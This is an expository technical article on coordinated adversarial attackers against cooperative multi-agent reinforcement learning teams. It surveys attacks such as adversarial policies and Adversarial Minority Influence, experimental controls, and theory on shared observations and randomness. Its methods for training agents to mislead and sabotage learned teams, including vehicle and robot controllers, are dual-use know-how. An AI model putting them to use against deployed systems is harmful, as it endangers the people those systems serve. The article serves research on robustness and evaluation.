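# Coordination between several attackers in multi-agent reinforcement learning

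## Cooperating teams, their attackers and the forms coordination can take

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents, by trial and error, to maximise one shared reward. Researchers study it for problems in which many controllers, such as traffic lights, self-driving vehicles or cellular base stations, serve a single goal. The agents learn to rely on one another, so one agent that behaves badly can spoil the work of the rest. Adversarial attacks exploit this reliance. Most early research gave the attacker a single agent to work with. Having several attackers raises the further questions of whether they do more damage when something links their behaviour than when each acts alone, and whether a team can learn to withstand them.

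### The team and its model

In reinforcement learning an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, over and over. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

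$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In a cooperative team, every agent receives the same reward $r_t$, so an agent cannot tell from the reward alone whether its own action or a teammate's produced it.

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

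- $I$, the set of $n$ agents, and $S$, the set of states the world can be in;
- $A_i$, the actions open to agent $i$ (one choice from every agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$);
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ takes the world from state $s$ to $s'$;
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, the reward, a single number for the whole team;
- $O_i$, the observations agent $i$ can receive, with $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$ when $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$;
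- $H$, the number of steps, and γ, the discount factor.

No agent sees the state itself. Each one remembers a history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations and acts on that, so its policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The agents choose separately, and the probability of a joint action is a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Once the agents' histories are known, one agent's random choice carries no information about another's. Some forms of coordination between attackers violate this property.

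Seeing only part of the state makes the best policy much harder to find. If every agent could see the full state, the effort of finding it would grow polynomially with the size of the problem. Amato describes the worst case for a Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps as essentially doubly exponential. In practice, both teams and attackers use policies learned by neural networks, which may not be optimal, so the damage a trained attacker does is only a lower bound on the damage an optimal one could do.

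*CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds attackers to the model by splitting the agents into a set $N$ of good agents and a set $M$ of malicious ones. It still calls the model a Dec-POMDP, though strictly the name no longer fits, because a Dec-POMDP has one reward and the two sides now have opposing goals. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the more general partially observable stochastic game, with one reward function for the team and an adversary reward $R^\alpha$ for the attackers. The adversary reward rises as the team does worse, and the simplest choice is the team's reward with the sign reversed.

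The two descriptions meet when the team is frozen, meaning that its policies no longer learn. Its members then behave like a piece of the environment, and one can fold them into the transition function. Writing $a^\alpha$ for the attackers' joint action and $a^\nu$ for the team's,

$$T_\alpha(s, a^\alpha, s') = \sum_{a^\nu} \pi^\nu(a^\nu \mid \cdot)\, T(s, a^\alpha, a^\nu, s')$$

If the team's members have memories, $s$ must include their contents. With the team frozen, the problem is a Dec-POMDP whose only agents are the attackers. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use this reduction to train their attackers in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Several attackers facing a frozen team are therefore a cooperative team themselves. Like any cooperative team, they each see only part of the environment and have trouble working out whose actions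 earned the reward, and they can use the same training methods.

The most common of those methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. *QMIX* (2018) introduced the method of that name, which gives each agent its own network for valuing actions and mixes those values into a team value. The team value never falls when an individual value rises, so it is highest when each agent picks the action it values most. MAPPO, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), improves each agent's policy directly, using a value network that takes global information as input and is needed only during training. Li and colleagues apply the same pattern to an attacker, which has access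 to the state and the reward while it learns but only to its own observation history when it attacks.

### A battle in SMAC

Many of the experiments use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues built on the strategy game StarCraft II (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019). Niu and colleagues call this benchmark "SMAC II", but it is not *SMACv2*, its 2022 successor. In the 8m battle, eight Marines (basic infantry with guns) fight eight others controlled by the game's scripted AI. In MMM, each side has one healer, two Marauders and seven Marines. In 1c3s5z, each side has one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots.

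Each unit on the team is a separate agent. It can see up to a distance of nine but shoot only up to six, so it usually has to move before it can fire. At each step it moves in one of four directions, attacks one particular enemy within range, or stops. It knows the distance, relative position, health and type of each unit in sight, and the last action of each teammate in sight. It cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one, and it has no channel for messages. The battle ends when one side is eliminated or time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so an attacker can make the team lose by delaying it, without getting it killed.

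*Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the shared reward at each step equals the damage done to the enemy, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. Experimenters can rescale these values, so win rates are easier to compare across papers than returns.

To win, the team must concentrate its fire. Suppose a Marine dies after eight hits, each of the team's eight Marines lands one hit per step, and the team suffers no losses. If each Marine picks a different target, all eight enemies keep shooting for eight steps, firing 64 shots. If all eight Marines pick the same target, one enemy dies per step and the enemies fire only 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 shots.

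Suppose one of the eight holds its fire. The other seven leave their target one hit from death, and if they all shoot at it again on the next step, six of those seven shots are wasted, which players call overkill. Each kill now takes two steps, and the enemy fires 72 shots, more than if the team had not concentrated its fire at all. A good team would aim the surplus shots at other enemies, but a team that has only trained with eight loyal members may not have learned to. Real battles also require more than concentrated fire. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, a simple script that had the whole team shoot the nearest enemy until it died did rather poorly across the benchmark.

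### Tampering with an agent, or just acting near it

The first attack on a cooperative team altered the observations of one of its members. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) first used reinforcement learning to find which of the chosen agent's actions would, at each moment, most reduce the team's long-run reward. It then altered the agent's observation just enough to make the agent's own network pick that action. In a SMAC battle, the team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The changes to the observation were small, totalling 8.3 on average across 96 features that each range from −1 to 1.

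For an attack like this, the attacker must be able to change the agent's input at every step, and the second stage of Lin and colleagues' attack also used the agent's network parameters. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) trains stand-in models to imitate the team, so the attacker doesn't need access to the real models' parameters. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) alter both the observations and the actions of a random subset of the team at every step. This is still one attacker with several victims, not several attackers.

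An adversarial policy needs no such access. The attacker is an agent in the shared environment that learns to use ordinary actions to mislead the agents that observe it, causing them to fail. A driver, for example, cannot alter the pixels in another car's camera but can drive oddly in front of it. Guo and colleagues count added adversarial agents as a form of action attack, while Li and colleagues separate "policy-based" attacks from those on observations. The second division is more useful for studying coordination, since an adversarial policy belongs to an agent with its own position, observations and choices.

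The idea comes from two-player games. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, froze their policies, and trained a new opponent against each for 20 million time steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched.

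Gleave and colleagues tested how the adversarial blocker beats the runner by blinding the runner to its opponent's position. The normal blocker's win rate against the blinded runner rose to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, so the attack had worked through what the runner saw. The evidence for this explanation is strongest in that one game. A re-implementation, the Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reproduced the effect of blinding there but not in the other games, where the observation holds the opponent's position relative to the victim. The team suspected that its blinding method was at fault. Both groups also found the attack much weaker against four-legged "ant" robots, whose bodies give the attacker fewer numbers to manipulate.

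Li and colleagues later extended adversarial policies to cooperative teams with Adversarial Minority Influence, an attack in which one member learns to mislead the others. All of these attacks target a team that has finished training. A separate literature covers attacks during training, which poison what the team learns or plant a hidden trigger in it.

### Inside the team, against it or beside it

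An attacker can hold any of three positions with respect to the team, and the position decides what it is able to do.

An attacker inside the team takes a member's place. In SMAC it cannot shoot its teammates, because the attack action only works on enemies. It can hold its fire, pick the wrong target, wander off or draw others after it, and its teammates see its position and last action whenever it is near. Niu and colleagues study this case with two to four attackers. Part of the damage comes from the team having fewer members fighting for it. If four of eight Marines become attackers, only four are left to fight the battle, whatever the attackers do, so a fair test of coordination has to hold the number of attackers constant.

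An opponent, like Gleave and colleagues' blocker, is an agent the team already expects to play against. It can harm the team directly as well as mislead it, and in a zero-sum game its ordinary goal and its adversarial goal are the same.

Bystanders take no part in the task at all. Peng and colleagues put neutral units on the SMAC battlefield and neutral cars on a simulated road, and trained them to make a chosen party fail. They assumed that the attackers know neither the victims' reward nor the full state, and learn only at the end of an episode how it turned out. Their adversary reward therefore adds up visible signs of trouble, such as damage to the victims and delay to their task, and a recurrent network learns to estimate it step by step from the attackers' own partial views. The victims' win rates fell steeply:

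| Setting | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8m | 95% | 8% |
| MMM | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars and three attackers | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car and three attackers | 72% | 28% |

So attackers can do great harm without belonging to either side. The comparison is with no attack, though, and does not show how much of the harm came from training the attackers together.

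### Forms of coordination

Coordination here means any link between the attackers' policies; some papers call it collusion. The word covers several things that can occur separately:

- Common reward. In Li and colleagues' model all attackers receive the same $R^\alpha$, so each one profits from damage that another does.
- Joint training. Peng and colleagues trained their bystanders together with QMIX on a total reward, while every other agent in the environment stayed fixed.
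- Shared observations. Niu and colleagues feed what every attacker sees into one network and give each attacker the result alongside its own view.
- Shared random choices. Two attackers who want to block the same one of two doors, and to stay unpredictable, can both follow a single coin toss.
- Division of roles. In one of Niu and colleagues' attacks some attackers behave normally and pass on what they see, while the others do the damage.

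Attackers can also coordinate their timing. In another of Niu and colleagues' attacks, each attacker predicts the value of the current moment, and the whole group attacks only when the average prediction exceeds a threshold.

These links do their work at different times. A common reward and joint training shape the policies beforehand. When the attack comes, each attacker can still act on its own history, and the product formula for joint policies still holds. Shared observations change what each policy depends on, from $h_i$ to something built from everyone's histories, and this requires a working channel between the attackers during the attack. A shared coin toss needs much less, since the attackers could agree on a list of tosses in advance. But it does break the product. With $z$ for the toss, the joint policy becomes

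$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_z p(z) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, z)$$

and the attackers' choices are now correlated even for someone who knows everything each of them has seen. With separate fair tosses the two attackers at the doors would end up apart half the time. With a common toss they never do, and the team still cannot guess which door they will block.

Experiments often change several of these links at once. In Niu and colleagues' attack, the network that merges observations learns together with the attackers' policy, so the attack introduces observation sharing and joint training at the same time. The term "independent" is also ambiguous. It means that each attacker acts only on its own observation, but the attackers may have been trained together on one reward, or separately and combined only for the attack. Separately trained attackers have had no incentive to avoid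 obstructing each other. Interference is the adversary reward that attackers lose by obstructing each other's actions or learning. To measure what one form of coordination contributes, an experiment would have to add that form and hold the others fixed. The measured gain from sharing observations, in particular, depends on the baseline.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

In most of the literature, "adversarial training" means a defence in which the team trains in the presence of attackers so that it learns to withstand them. The phrase can also suggest the process that produces the attackers, which is called attacker training here and usually targets a frozen team. The two often happen in the same experiment and have opposite effects on the team's results.

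A frozen team is a realistic target because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then fix it so that further learning cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the team also makes the attackers' problem easier to study, because it does not change while they learn. Once the team adapts, the problem no longer reduces to a Dec-POMDP for the attackers alone, and results obtained against a frozen team may not hold.

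A defender can adapt by training against a finished attacker, after which it is frozen again. It can also take turns learning with the attacker, as in ATLA, or use a learning rule with the worst case built in. M3DDPG does the latter by training each agent on the assumption that the others will act against it. Guo and colleagues tested defences of this kind, each designed for tampering with either observations or actions, and found that none held up when they tampered with both.

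Gleave and colleagues tried the first way on their runner. Retraining cut the adversarial blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to deal with the normal blocker. Mixing both blockers into the retraining restored much of that ability, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. The researchers then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversarial blockers from scratch, which won at least as often as the old one had. The new blockers won by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining had perhaps protected the runner from visual confusion but not from tripping.

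## How one attacker learns to mislead a team

Gleave and colleagues' blocker had one victim to mislead, but an attacker inside a cooperative team has several. They react to each other as well as to the attacker, so a change in one member's behaviour spreads to the rest. The attacker also has to change their behaviour in ways that hurt the team, because a Marine that switches targets in response to the attacker may still be helping to win. Adversarial Minority Influence, the 2023 attack by Li and colleagues, has a separate mechanism for each difficulty. The name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means a few people winning a majority over to their view.

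The attacker takes the place of one member of a frozen team. It can't choose which member, and it doesn't know the other members' networks or their reward. The method changes only the adversary reward that the attacker maximises during training.

### Building the adversary reward

The method starts with a predictor, a neural network $p_\phi$ that takes the state and everyone's current actions and gives a probability for each action a team member might take next. It learns from recorded play, by maximising the log-probability of what the members really did:

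$$\max_\phi \sum_i \sum_t \log p_\phi(a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

With a predictor, one can estimate how strongly the attacker's action now is tied to member $i$'s action one step later. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy, written $H$, measures the uncertainty: it is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. So

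$$I(a^\alpha_t;\, a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t) = H(a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t) - H(a^\nu_{t+1,i} \mid s_t, a^\alpha_t, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t)$$

Mutual information is a poor goal for an attacker because it doesn't distinguish the attacker influencing the team from the team influencing the attacker. Only the attacker's policy can change, so the easiest way to raise mutual information is for the attacker to fit itself to the team. For example, an attacker that steps north whenever it can tell that a teammate is about to go north has high mutual information with that teammate but no effect on it. The subtracted entropy term, which depends on $a^\alpha_t$, rewards this conformity. Li and colleagues call this term majority influence and drop it.

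They keep the other entropy, "minority influence", and compute it by averaging the predictions over all the actions the attacker's policy might have taken. The attacker then gains nothing by matching its action to a teammate's. The remaining term doesn't strictly measure influence, because it is high whenever a teammate's next action is hard to predict, even if the attacker did nothing to cause that.

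The next change reduces this problem. Maximising entropy is the same as pushing the predicted distribution towards the uniform one, in which every action is equally likely. Li and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with a target, so the attacker tries to push each teammate towards a particular harmful action instead of randomness.

A second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", picks the targets. It sees the full state, proposes one action for each teammate at every step, and learns by reinforcement to maximise the adversary reward. It never acts in the environment. Its proposals matter only because the attacker earns a bonus when the predicted behaviour comes close to them. The two learn together, so the oracle can propose drastic actions for teammates the attacker influences strongly and milder ones for the rest. Writing $a^\tau_{t+1,i}$ for the proposal and $d$ for closeness,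 the bonus is

$$I^\alpha_t = \sum_i d\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi^\alpha}\big[p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, \tilde a, \mathbf{a}^\nu_t)\big],\; a^\tau_{t+1,i}\Big)$$

and the attacker maximises

$$r^{\text{AMI}}_t = r^\alpha_t + \lambda I^\alpha_t$$

where $r^\alpha_t$ is the plain adversary reward and λ the weight of the bonus. In SMAC, $d$ is minus the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a distribution with all its weight on the target. If the predictor gives the target action probability $p$, this works out at $-2(1-p)$, so raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the bonus for that teammate from −1.5 to −0.5. With λ = 0 the method reduces to that of Gleave and colleagues.

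Attacker training repeats five steps: play some episodes, update the predictor, update the oracle, recompute the rewards, and update the attacker. Li and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge when the state and action sets are finite. However, their update averages over the current policies instead of picking the best action, so the proof covers only the evaluation of fixed policies. In practice the attacker, the oracle and the predictor all change at once, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

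### Twelve simulated tasks and ten robots

The simulated tasks were six SMAC battles and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, in which several agents each control some joints of one simulated robot and try to make it run fast. The victims had learned with MAPPO, and the first agent in the list always became the attacker. The competing attacks were three adversarial-policy methods from two-player games, including Gleave and colleagues', and an observation attack adapted to control the agent's actions directly. Over five random seeds, Adversarial Minority Influence did best in 10 of the 12 tasks. The SMAC score counts losses on both sides, so it ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how many more battles the team lost.

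In the physical test, ten small wheeled robots started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather. The team and the attackers learned in simulation, then ran on the robots without further learning. Over ten trials per method, the attack's adversary reward averaged 5.43 points higher than the best competitor's, and its lead over every competitor was statistically significant (p < 0.05).

The robots' behavior is more informative than the score, because the adversary reward here is the distance between all the robots, including the attacker, and an attacker can increase it simply by driving away. The competing attackers did this, while the other nine robots gathered as usual. Adversarial Minority Influence was the only attack under which a teammate left the group and joined the attacker. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the attacker can mislead a teammate, though it misled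 only one of the nine.

Li and colleagues ran their ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, on one SMAC battle and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with one agent for each of its six joints. Removing the targets or restoring the majority-influence term weakened the attack in both. In HalfCheetah, restoring that term made the attack weaker than Gleave and colleagues' method, which has no bonus. Plain mutual information as the bonus also often did worse than no bonus, and it did worse as its weight increased. These results support dropping the majority-influence term.

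The choice of λ matters too. The best of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 was 0.1 in the SMAC battle and 1 in HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that a large bonus destabilises the value network and gives too much weight to the predictor's errors. The choice of closeness measure made little difference.

In a battle of ten Marines against eleven, the team failed in two ways. It split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, so the first group faced the whole enemy force and died, and the enemy then concentrated its fire on the second. The Marines also shot at different enemies and failed to finish them off. The attacker itself walked up to the enemy at the end and was killed.

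The oracle's proposals fit both failures. Early on, it proposed that two members go north while others headed straight east to the enemy, and during the fight it proposed a different target for each of three members. For the two members that the attacker influenced most, the proposals converged on specific actions. For a third member, which was harder to influence, they were more random, as if any departure from good play would be enough. A proposal doesn't prove that the attacker influenced a member, though, since one member kept going east when the oracle proposed going west or standing still.

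### Misled, or just one member short?

Peng and colleagues object that these results do not establish why the team fails. The team might lose only because the captured member no longer does its job. They report that in their own experiments, just making one member act at random greatly raised the failure rate, though they give no figure.

The objection doesn't affect one part of Li and colleagues' case. All the attacks they compared took over the same member, so the loss of that member can't by itself explain why one attack works better than another. But they compared only learned attackers, with no absent, idle or random member as a baseline, so we don't know how much of the total damage comes from misleading the team.

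Two other papers did include a random member. Lin and colleagues ran one in the first stage of their work, where they controlled one of five units directly before turning to its observations. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), took over one agent in each of three environments. Their strongest attack cut the team's reward by 33% in the least affected environment and by 89.6% in the most affected one. That range is often a reader's first impression of what a single attacker can do, and the comparison with a random policy changes how it looks:

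| Task and members captured | Measure | No attack | Random member | Best trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 2s3z, one of five (Lin) | Win rate | 99.8% | 3.4% | 0% |
| SMAC 2s3z, one of five (Lin) | Team reward | 20.00 | 11.10 | 9.35 |
| SMAC 3m, one of three (Liu) | Win rate | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cooperative navigation, one of three (Liu) | Landmarks covered | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Physical deception, one of two (Liu) | Distance from target | 0.163 | 0.540 | 0.427 |

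In Lin and colleagues' battle, having one member act at random accounts for 84% of the fall in reward and nearly all of the fall in win rate. In physical deception, where the team has to keep an opponent from working out which landmark is the target, the random policy did more harm than either trained attacker. A simple rule that attacks only when the captured agent strongly prefers one action was more effective still, at 0.688. These are Liu and colleagues' figures for attackers that know the team's policies and control the captured agent at every step. When the attackers intervened in only a quarter of the steps, the 3m win rate was 32% with random actions and 18% to 21% with the other attacks, so choosing actions or moments well did make the attacks more harmful.

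The trained attackers also behaved much like absent members. Lin and colleagues' attacker left its team at once, hid until the battle was nearly over and then went out to be killed, luring teammates only at times. In 3m, most of Liu and colleagues' attackers did the same. Some attackers did mislead their teammates. In cooperative navigation, where three agents should cover three landmarks, one attacker left its landmark just before a teammate reached another, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between the two empty landmarks.

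However, a random member seems to do more harm than a missing one. If the navigation team covered a third fewer landmarks after losing one of its three agents, it would still cover 1.07 of them, but with a random member it covered 0.50. Some of the extra harm probably comes from teammates reacting to the random movements. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) describes a case in which one member began to act at random and a healthy teammate stopped acting sensibly too.

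A member that does nothing can harm its team by more than the loss of its own work, without misleading anyone. In the battle of eight Marines against eight described earlier, one Marine that held its fire raised the number of enemy shots from 36 to 72. If the other seven had aimed their surplus shots at the next enemy, the number would have been 45. So 9 of the 36 extra shots came from the loss of one Marine's fire, and the other 27 came from the team's failure to adjust. The algorithm in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for actions by the captured members that stay harmful even after the others have changed their own actions, within a limit, to compensate.

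### The control, and why it matters more with several attackers

To separate these effects, an experiment needs a control in which the same number of members are absent, idle or random. Let $J_0$ be the full team's average return, $J_{\text{control}}(m)$ its return with $m$ such members, and $J_{\text{attack}}(m)$ its return with $m$ trained attackers in the same positions. Then

$$J_0 - J_{\text{attack}}(m) = \big[J_0 - J_{\text{control}}(m)\big] + \big[J_{\text{control}}(m) - J_{\text{attack}}(m)\big]$$

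The first bracket is the harm from losing $m$ members, and the second is the additional harm from the attackers' learned behaviour. The positions have to match because losing the only healer in MMM affects the team differently from losing one of its seven Marines.

It would be best to run all three versions of the control. An absent member looks to its teammates like a dead or distant one, which they have encountered in training. An idle member still draws enemy fire, which helps the team, but its teammates may wait for it. A member that acts randomly sometimes shoots an enemy or confuses a teammate. If an attack does no more damage than these controls, there is no reason to think it misled the team.

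With several attackers, the team loses more simply because those members no longer contribute, and this loss alone can bring the win rate to zero. If four of the eight Marines are removed and the other four play perfectly, the enemy still fires 72 shots. That is 18 for each remaining Marine, and eight hits kill. The team therefore loses regardless of what the missing four would have done as attackers. In such a battle, coordinated and independent attackers would both hold the win rate at zero, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that coordination adds nothing. Experiments with two to four attackers, like those of Niu and colleagues, therefore need the control with members missing more than Li and colleagues' did. They also need battles that the team can still win without those members.

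One way to avoid the problem is to keep the team intact. Peng and colleagues' attackers are bystanders, so the team loses no member. The team had also trained among bystanders that moved at random, so their presence was nothing new. Another way is to give the team a spare member. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, used a battle of four Marines against three, which becomes an even fight when one of the four turns against its team. They also tested members that acted at random separately from trained attackers, and captured each member in turn.

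A battle between equal numbers isn't necessarily a fair test, because a team that has always had the advantage may never have learned to fight without it. In the same experiments, teams trained with ordinary MAPPO had not mastered concentrated fire or well-timed retreats. But the battle did make it easy to see how an attacker misleads its teammates. In teams trained with M3DDPG, or with the method it builds on, the attacker simply moved down the map, and two of its three teammates followed, leaving the last one alone against three enemies.

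## What coordination can add in principle

Trained attackers often fall short of their best possible policy, so experiments can't show how much a form of coordination could help. Theoretical analysis can show this by assuming that the attackers act optimally. The benefit depends on whether the team under attack adapts. If the team's policy is fixed, sharing observations can turn an attack that works half the time into one that always works, but sharing random choices adds nothing. If the team adapts, sharing random choices can help a great deal, and in the worst case the advantage doubles with each added attacker.

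### Sharing observations against a frozen team

With the team frozen, the attackers face a Dec-POMDP of their own. Let $U(\pi)$ be the expected adversary return of a joint policy $\pi$. An attacker that sees what the others see can still ignore everything except its own history $h_i$, so any joint policy available without sharing is still available with it. The best policy in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller set inside it:

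$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{share}}} U(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{ind}}} U(\pi)$$

Niu and colleagues prove this result for damage, which they define as the team's normal return minus its return under attack. Their proof uses David Blackwell's 1953 comparison of information sources. If one can compute signal $Y_2$ from signal $Y_1$, someone who sees $Y_1$ can do at least as well in any decision problem as someone who sees $Y_2$. Blackwell considered a single decision maker. Here there are several attackers, but they share one reward, and the argument about larger and smaller sets is enough for them.

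The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but its inequality is weak, so it holds even if sharing adds nothing. Niu and colleagues also write that sharing can bring about "nonlinear amplification of disruptive effects", but the theorem does not support that claim.

Sharing can also lower the attackers' optimum, because an attacker may be unable to recover its own observation from what is shared. In the formal definition, each attacker acts on a fused signal $\tilde o = F(o_1, \dots, o_m)$, and the proof wrongly assumes that attacker $i$ can recover $o_i$ from $\tilde o$ because $o_i$ went into it. Suppose each of two attackers sees a random bit, and they succeed if each plays its own bit. Without sharing they always succeed. If they instead see only the average of the two bits, they know both bits when it is 0 or 1, but when it is ½ they can't tell which of them saw the 1 and can only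 guess. They then succeed three quarters of the time. Niu and colleagues' network avoids the problem because it gives each attacker its own observation alongside the fused signal.

The theorem also compares optimal policies, which a learning algorithm may not find. *Goal-oriented Tensor* (2023) reports that finding them is doubly exponential in the worst case when the number of steps is finite, and undecidable when it is infinite. For games written out as a tree of moves, *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions* (2021) reports that deciding whether two cooperating players can reach a given score is NP-hard even when they have no opponent. Attackers facing a frozen team are in this position.

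Attackers who share all their observations are in effect a single agent controlling several bodies, which makes the search for a good joint strategy easier in one respect. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) lists the planning problem as solvable in polynomial time, for a game written out as a tree, when team members can communicate privately during play. But sharing also gives each attacker's network a longer input to interpret. If attackers do better with shared observations in an experiment, the reason may be that the optimum is higher or only that it is easier to find, and the theorem covers only the higher optimum.

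### When another attacker's view matters

A small example shows how much sharing can help. Two attackers each see one random bit, $b_1$ for the first and $b_2$ for the second. The attack succeeds only if both play the exclusive-or of the bits, $b_1 \oplus b_2$, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

If the attackers share their bits, they always succeed. Without sharing, their best success rate is ½. Attacker 1 knows $b_1$, but the right answer also depends on $b_2$, so it is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Whatever rule attacker 1 follows, it is right half the time, so the pair can't succeed more often than that. They reach ½ if both always play 0, because both are then right whenever the bits are equal.

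Even a success rate of ½ requires a common plan. An attacker on its own is right half the time whatever rule it follows, so separate training gives it no reason to settle on "always 0". If both attackers guess at random, they succeed a quarter of the time. If one settles on 0 and the other on 1, they never succeed. The difference between observation-sharing attackers and separately trained ones in an experiment therefore can't all be attributed to sharing, because joint training alone could have brought the attackers to ½.

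One-way sharing does not help here. If attacker 1 sends its bit to attacker 2, attacker 2 can compute the answer, but attacker 1 still has to guess.

Tasks where sharing adds nothing are just as easy to find. If each attacker scores a point for playing its own bit, both can score every point without help. Sharing can't raise the optimum if no attacker would change its best action on learning what the others see. This happens when the attackers already see the same things, as two units standing side by side in SMAC nearly do. Sharing also adds little when the most harmful behaviour hardly depends on the situation. For example, the attacker in Lin and colleagues' battle left its team at once and hid, and a second attacker's view of the battlefield would have made little difference to what it did.

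The theory thus allows any gain from zero upwards. It is compatible with the gains that Niu and colleagues measured in SMAC, which were at most about 6%, but it would also have been compatible with much larger ones.

### One more attacker

Turning another member of a frozen team into an attacker can't lower the optimum either, on two conditions. The new attacker must be able to copy the normal behaviour of the member it replaces, and the adversary reward must have the same definition before and after. The original attackers can then do exactly what they did before while the new one plays as the loyal member would have. Writing $V(m)$ for the best return of $m$ attackers,

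$$V(m+1) \ge V(m)$$

Niu and colleagues' model explicitly allows copying, and their disguised attack depends on it. The new attacker can raise the optimum even without doing anything unusual, if it passes on something the others couldn't see.

Both conditions can fail in practice. If the adversary reward counts the loyal members killed, two attackers in a team of eight Marines can score at most six and three attackers at most five, even if the whole team dies. An attacker without access to the team's network has to learn to imitate a loyal member from scratch. The larger group must also include the smaller one, because capturing three Marines may well do less harm than capturing one Marine and the only healer.

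If the conditions hold and an experiment still finds that a larger group earned less, the cause is either chance or a failure of learning, because the larger group's optimum is no lower.

The same argument applies to choosing when to attack and to dividing roles. An optimal attacker that can copy normal behaviour will do so whenever this leads to the most total damage, so a separate trigger can't raise the maximum damage. Niu and colleagues prove that their disguised attack does at least as well as constant attacking, and their spied attack at least as well as the disguised one. But these theorems are about a weighted score that adds damage and stealth and subtracts cost. The proofs assume that the damage from different moments adds up, and they let the attackers act only at moments that contribute positively to the score. Leaving out the negative contributions raises the total by construction.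 In a battle, the moments depend on each other. Luring a Marine away at one step may only help if the attacker keeps the Marine away at the next.

### Why a frozen team makes shared randomness worthless

Suppose the attackers toss a shared coin $z$ before the battle and follow plan $\pi_z$. Their expected return is the average over the plans, and an average can't exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_z p(z)\, U(\pi_z) \;\le\; \max_z U(\pi_z)$$

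Attackers who use a shared coin to choose between two plans do at least as well by always following the better plan. They can also drop private randomness, one attacker at a time, without doing worse. If the other attackers' policies are fixed, an attacker's random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these does as well as the mixture. This is why every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy with no randomness, a general result in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011). Such a policy makes the attackers completely predictable, but a frozen team can't take advantage of that. The argument holds even if the team's own frozen policies are random.

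This argument assumes that attackers remember what they have seen and done. For a single agent without memory, *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) guarantees a deterministic choice only on observations that identify the state. With several memoryless attackers, a shared coin can be worth something even against a frozen team. Take two attackers who see the same thing at both steps of a two-step task, can't count steps, and must both play A in one step and both play B in the other. A deterministic rule repeats itself and always fails. If each attacker tosses its own coin at each step, they succeed one time in eight:

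$$2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$$

If the attackers share a coin toss at each step, their actions always match, and they succeed whenever the two tosses differ, which is half the time. If they had memory, they would not need coins, because they could both play A first and B second.

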